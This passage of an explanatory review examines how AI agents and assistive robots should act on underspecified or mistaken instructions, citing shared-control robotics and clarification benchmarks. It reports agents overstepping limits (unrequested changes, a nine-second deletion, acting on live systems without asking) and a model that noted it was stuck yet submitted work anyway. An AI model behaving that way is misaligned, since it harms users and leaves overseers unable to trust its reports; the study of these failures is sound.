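Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. A robot that relies only on the evidence in the orders should nearly always choose the ordered action, because some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. If it often chooses differently, its model is probably missing features and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

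The theorem fits the joystick user better than the checkout user because it assumes that mistakes are random, and random mistakes tend to cancel over many instructions. The checkout user's mistake is systematic. If they ask ten times for a module that pays again, a robot that assumes random mistakes becomes more confident that they want repeat payments. To infer what they want, the robot would have to consider that they might be wrong about what a timeout means. Milli and colleagues suggest modeling people with false beliefs in later work. The theorem applies even less to the essay writer, because it assumes that $\theta$ already exists and the person knows it.

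### The case for sticking to the request

Milli and colleagues count only how good the result is, with no separate penalty for disobeying. Users may care about the disobedience itself. People who steered a robot arm didn't clearly prefer the assistance that made them faster, and some disliked the loss of control. One of Kim and colleagues' participants complained that "the AI removed all of an idea, when I asked it to adjust it". Even if the new version was better, the participant had asked only for an adjustment.

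Wanting a result also doesn't authorise every way of achieving it. Suppose the payment logs show that the old system charged some customers twice last month. The company might well want to refund them, but the user only asked for a retry module. Making the module check whether a payment went through is part of that job, while issuing refunds is a separate job that nobody gave the agent.

TiGanEval's score might not reflect this difference, because it counts the requirements an agent meets and doesn't separately penalize unrequested changes. UnderSpecBench counts both unrequested changes and actions on the wrong target as violations. Training an agent only to do well on TiGanEval might encourage it to overreach.

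The companies that build these models have published views on how much to leave to a model's judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for prioritising and reconciling instructions. OpenAI wants its models to follow applicable instructions from the company, developers and users, even in cases where some people would disagree with the result. It says that it values human autonomy, and that training models to obey only instructions it considered good for society would mean judging morality on everyone's behalf.

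This is a reason not to override users, but it mainly concerns instructions someone might disapprove of. It doesn't settle what it means to follow an instruction based on a mistake. The checkout user is entitled to decide how the service handles payments, but hasn't decided that customers should pay twice.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from Claude. Anthropic says it wants Claude to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. It accepts that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps some rules for especially high-stakes behaviour. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude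 to be "good"* (2026) quotes a related ideal, that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

Anthropic is writing about its own rules for Claude, but the same trade-off applies to a user's instruction. An agent that follows the instruction literally is predictable, but in the checkout case it will charge people twice. An agent that uses its judgement may prevent this, or it may replace a documented rule with its own, as some agents do.

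The choice is harder if the user might already know the facts. A company could decide to retry every timed-out payment immediately and refund the duplicates later, because lost orders cost it more than refunds. Its developer might type the same instruction as the user who has never looked at the logs. An agent that adds a check without saying so would help that user but overrule the developer. If the agent first says that most timed-out payments went through, either person can decide what the module should do.

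## Correction and questions after the first command

An agent that tells the checkout user about the payment logs has to wait for a reply, and the user may be away. A person steering a robot arm is present for the whole task. They send the robot new evidence of their goal many times a second, watch what it does, and can turn away if the fork heads for the wrong dish.

### Steering now and writing in advance

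The timing matters because Aronson and Admoni's regret bound relies on users being more accurate when more is at stake, and users can do this only if they see each choice as it comes up. Someone who writes an instruction has to foresee the choices. A developer who has forgotten that there are two copies of a project won't take extra care to specify which one, however much harm a mistake would do.

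Suppose a job includes a choice between two options, and the user has a 20% chance of overlooking it when writing the instruction. A user who thinks of the choice clearly states which option they want. If the user overlooks the choice, the agent guesses and is wrong half the time, so the expected loss is 10% of the loss from a wrong choice. The table compares this invented case with the joystick bound for two actions.

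| Loss from the wrong choice | Expected loss with a joystick, at most | Expected loss with an instruction written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 1.0 |

People probably overlook important details less often than trivial ones. But if the stakes rose from 1 to 10, the chance of overlooking a detail would have to fall from 20% to 2% to keep the expected loss the same. There is no reason to expect that chance to fall for facts the user doesn't know.

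Many people who use coding agents avoid part of this problem by working in short rounds. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent typically worked for about 20 seconds after a message, and in nine cases out of ten for less than a minute and a half. Only one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Most of these users could therefore see a result and object to it quickly. That is soon enough to correct reversible mistakes, but not to stop something like the PocketOS deletion, which took only nine seconds.

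### Making the next push more revealing

A robot can also try to learn more from each push. Hindsight optimisation never does this, and modal control can leave the goal unclear even when the user steers perfectly. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) addresses both problems by having the robot choose the control mode. The user still steers, but in the mode where the next push should reveal the most about what they want.

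To choose a mode, the robot simulates how its goal probabilities would change if the user pushed in each possible direction. It looks a short time ahead and calculates three numbers:

- Γ, the probability of the most likely goal
- Λ, the sum of the differences between every pair of goals
- Ω, the difference between the two most likely goals

It then looks further ahead and calculates Υ, which measures how differently the goals' probabilities would change if the movement continued. The score for a direction of motion $k$ is

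$$D_k = w\,(\Gamma\,\Lambda\,\Omega) + (1-w)\,\Upsilon$$

where Gopinath and Argall set $w$ to 0.5. The robot adds up the scores for pushing either way along $k$, combines the scores of all the directions in a mode, and selects the mode with the highest total.

Suppose the mug is on the left and the bowl is on the right at the same height. If a push to the left would raise the mug's probability to 0.9, the three short-term numbers are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and their product is 0.58. A push up would leave both probabilities at 0.5, so the product is zero. The robot would therefore choose the mode for moving left and right.

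In a pilot study with eight people, this help significantly reduced the number of button presses. It was more useful with more limited input devices and on more complex tasks. Participants differed widely in how often they requested it, but mostly did so early in the task, when the robot had the least information about the goal. Eight people are too few to show how well the method would work for users in general. The score measures only what the robot would learn, so a user who needs to lower the fork next may have to switch modes again right after the revealing push.

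Users can also respond to what the robot is doing with spoken corrections, which LILAC, Cui and colleagues' extension of LILA, accepts at any point during the movement. In their example, the user asks the robot to put a book on a shelf and later adds "Tilt down a little bit!" Few people would think to include that in the first instruction. Once the book is in front of the shelf, the user can see the problem, and a few words are enough because the robot's position makes the rest of the meaning clear.

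### When a question is worth its cost

Software agents usually act too fast for this kind of steering, but they can ask before they act. Suppose an agent's best guess is right with probability $p$, a wrong action means a loss of $L$, and a question costs $c$ in delay and in the user's attention. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs only $c$, so the agent should ask when

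$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.8, a wrong action has a loss of 10 and asking a question has a loss of 1. Acting then has an expected loss of 2, so the agent should ask. If $p$ rises to 0.95, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the agent should act. But if the loss from a wrong action is also raised to 100, the expected loss is 5 and the agent should ask. The agents in UnderSpecBench mostly failed to show this pattern, acting almost as readily on live systems as on contained ones.

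The rule is a simple case of a value-of-information calculation, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). Its main assumption is that the answer settles the matter. If the answer does so only with probability $s$, and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, asking is worth $s(1-p)L$. With $s$ at 0.4, the question in the first example is worth 0.8, which is no longer enough to justify asking. The checkout user would simply confirm the request to pay again, so $s$ is close to zero unless the agent includes the evidence from the logs in its question.

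The agent also needs a realistic estimate of $p$. If it estimates that its guess is 95% likely to be right when the true figure is 80%, it will act in the first example and lose 2 on average, instead of the 1 it would lose by asking.

### Noticing that something is missing

To test whether agents ask questions when they should, researchers usually remove something from a complete task. *ClarEval* (2026) uses three methods to turn 750 programming problems into 2,250 ambiguous ones. One removes the goal and leaves only the context, and another removes premises that the solution depends on. An agent can hardly overlook a missing goal, but it may fill in a missing premise with an assumption instead of asking.

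In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the first step, noticing that information is missing. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 reports of software problems as summaries too vague to work from. Agents received either the full report or the summary and could ask a simulated user questions. The researchers used a neutral prompt, which told agents to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one, which told them that success depended on having all the relevant details. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a vague summary and how often it asked about a complete report.

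| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made some of them ask more without making them better at judging when to ask. Llama, for example, asked about nearly everything. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored first and asked later would have appeared to miss the gap in the instructions.

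When the prompt required models to ask questions, every model solved significantly more of the vague tasks, with improvements of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama reached 54%. Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly the same amount of information, but Qwen asked about six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about code details that the person reporting the problem wouldn't know.

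### Gaps that appear during the work

The tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) have gaps that mostly become visible only once the agent has started, whereas the summary in Ambig-SWE was vague from the start. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half code repairs, with three to five gaps in each. One database task refers to "quick pit stops" without defining quick, and another is to find patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. Human reviewers checked that an agent couldn't find or easily guess the answers. A simulated person answers the agent's questions only if they are about one of the gaps.

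The table shows the results for queries first and code repairs second. An agent succeeded if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 67.3% | 5.3% / 2.0% | 14.0% / 23.5% | 55.3% / 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 67.3% | 17.3% / 1.3% | 22.7% / 27.0% | 54.3% / 52.3% |
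| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 84.7% | 35.3% / 5.3% | 59.2% / 36.2% | 35.6% / 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 69.1% | 39.3% / 9.4% | 61.2% / 34.6% | 54.3% / 26.3% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, but the drop is large throughout. The scoring accounts for some of the drop because a single unresolved gap fails the task, so an agent can ask about most gaps and still fail most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61.2% of the gaps in the queries. If a task has four gaps and the agent has that chance of finding each one independently, it will find all four in 14% of attempts. The chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to the 39.3% it achieved.

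In another test, Opus received the description of each query task but couldn't look at the database, and it asked about only 11% of the gaps. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of these gaps, because the description doesn't reveal them.

A model may also notice a gap and not ask about it. In 45% of one category of failures, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The percentage is approximate because Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify these failures.

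They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On the per-question points alone, a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a real gap. The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its code repairs, and training on code repairs improved its queries. The test sets had only 30 tasks each, but this transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than which details database queries tend to omit.

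### Gaps that don't stop the agent

A missing goal usually hinders an agent, but a missing constraint may not. AM-Bench, by Huang and colleagues, tests this difference in 20,160 runs across 48 tasks, five models and four harnesses. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the full instruction.

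| Missing information | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimate with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions omitted a constraint, agents finished as many tasks as with full instructions, but never within the constraints. This is partly because the researchers offered the agents restricted tools and judged them by rules they hadn't seen. But the agents also seldom asked questions. The estimated gains imply that they did so in roughly 4% of runs with a missing constraint, compared with about 30% with a missing goal.

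Agents therefore seem to ask mainly when they can't continue, but being stuck is a poor guide to when a question matters to the user. Under the asking rule, an agent has at least as much reason to ask about a gap that lets it continue and cause damage as about one that leaves it with nothing to do.

The harness, the loop that developers set up around the model, also affected how often agents asked questions. Agents running the same models asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs with a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5–10.7% with the other three.

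### How long an answer stays useful

In an example from Gulati and colleagues, an agent takes 30 steps to build a table of quarterly results before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They express the declining value of an answer as

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1-C(t))$$

where $V(t)$ is the value of the answer at time $t$. They define $C(t)$ as the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail. Taken literally, this makes an answer worthless if the very first action depended on it. The formula makes more sense if $C(t)$ is the share of all such work that the agent has already done.

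To measure the decline, Gulati and colleagues gave agents the missing information at set points in 84 of the shortened tasks from Pu and colleagues' benchmark. Each point was a percentage of the number of actions the same model typically needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instruction |
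|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was nearly as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the 30% point. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action. According to the abstract, any clarification in the second half is worse than none. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, because even the agents that received the information last scored well above those that never received it.

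One reason may be that an agent can rewrite code it has just written. Another is that some SWE-Bench Pro tasks needed only one action, so every message arrived at the same moment, however late it was meant to be. Each row also covers only 18 to 31 task-model combinations. It is plausible that early answers generally help more, but the exact point at which answers stop helping is not well established.

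In 300 other sessions, the agents could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), and Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of its questions may explain this. But they describe GPT-5.2's questions as specific and Claude's as broad, so a difference in how well the models did the work seems at least as likely an explanation.

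Answers help more when they come early, but the HiL-Bench results show that an agent often can't know what to ask until it has explored its environment. A sensible compromise is for the agent to start with steps that change nothing, such as reading files and inspecting the database, and to ask before making the first change that depends on the answer.

### How developers correct their agents

Baumann and colleagues found that in real coding sessions, users stepped in about 16 times as often as Claude Code asked for clarification. Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5% and objected to its finished response in another 45.7%. The 3% figure may count only questions asked through a dedicated tool and miss those in ordinary text. McCain and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a much higher share of turns in which the agent stopped.

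A clarifying question from the agent wouldn't have prevented every objection. Baumann and colleagues sort users' objections into corrections, rejections and reports that something still doesn't work. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, the page that introduces a project, but the agent began to install software. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, so the first instruction had evidently been clear enough and the agent had failed to follow it.

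Users' goals were usually stable. The most common kind of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, who keeps the same goal but corrects how the agent pursues it. People who changed their minds about the goal accounted for no more than 8% of sessions. Similarly, when people steer a robot arm, most pushes adjust the path to a dish they have already chosen. This pattern also helps explain why a single sentence so often fails to finish the job. It may identify the goal, but the user's standards for the result emerge only when there is a result to judge.

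Many users also stepped in when asked to approve a plan, before the agent had changed anything. Presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. This is partly because the agent stops there for a decision anyway, but it still suggests that people read plans and reject some of them. A plan can expose a misunderstanding even when the agent is confident of the wrong goal and so has no reason to ask a clarifying question.

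These sessions come from early adopters who work on public projects, and 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. A language model labelled the objections. If users gave up and discarded everything, the session may not appear in the data, so the true failure rate could be higher.

### When users stop reading

Every question and approval request takes some of the user's attention. Gulati and colleagues cite research by Adamczyk and Bailey in which the effect of an interruption on people's work depended on its timing. The cost $c$ in the asking rule therefore isn't fixed. A question disrupts the user less while they are still at the keyboard than after they have turned to something else, which is another reason to ask early.

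Too many requests may also teach users to approve without reading. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This is consistent with habitual approval but doesn't prove it, because careful users would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. To prove it, a study would need to find that users approve requests they would have rejected on a closer look.

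If habit does play a part, each trivial request that encourages it makes the important requests less effective, and the simple rule leaves this out. In the earlier example with a loss of 100, the agent's guess had a 5% chance of being wrong, so a question that the user read would prevent an expected loss of 5. If the user reads only one request in ten and approves the rest unread, the question prevents an expected loss of only 0.5.

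The content of a request also matters. A permission request typically shows the command the agent is about to run. A developer asked to approve deleting a branch called temp/login-test may read every word and still approve it, because they have forgotten that two other old login branches exist. The question "There are three old login branches. Which one do you mean?" takes no longer to read and includes the fact the developer had forgotten.
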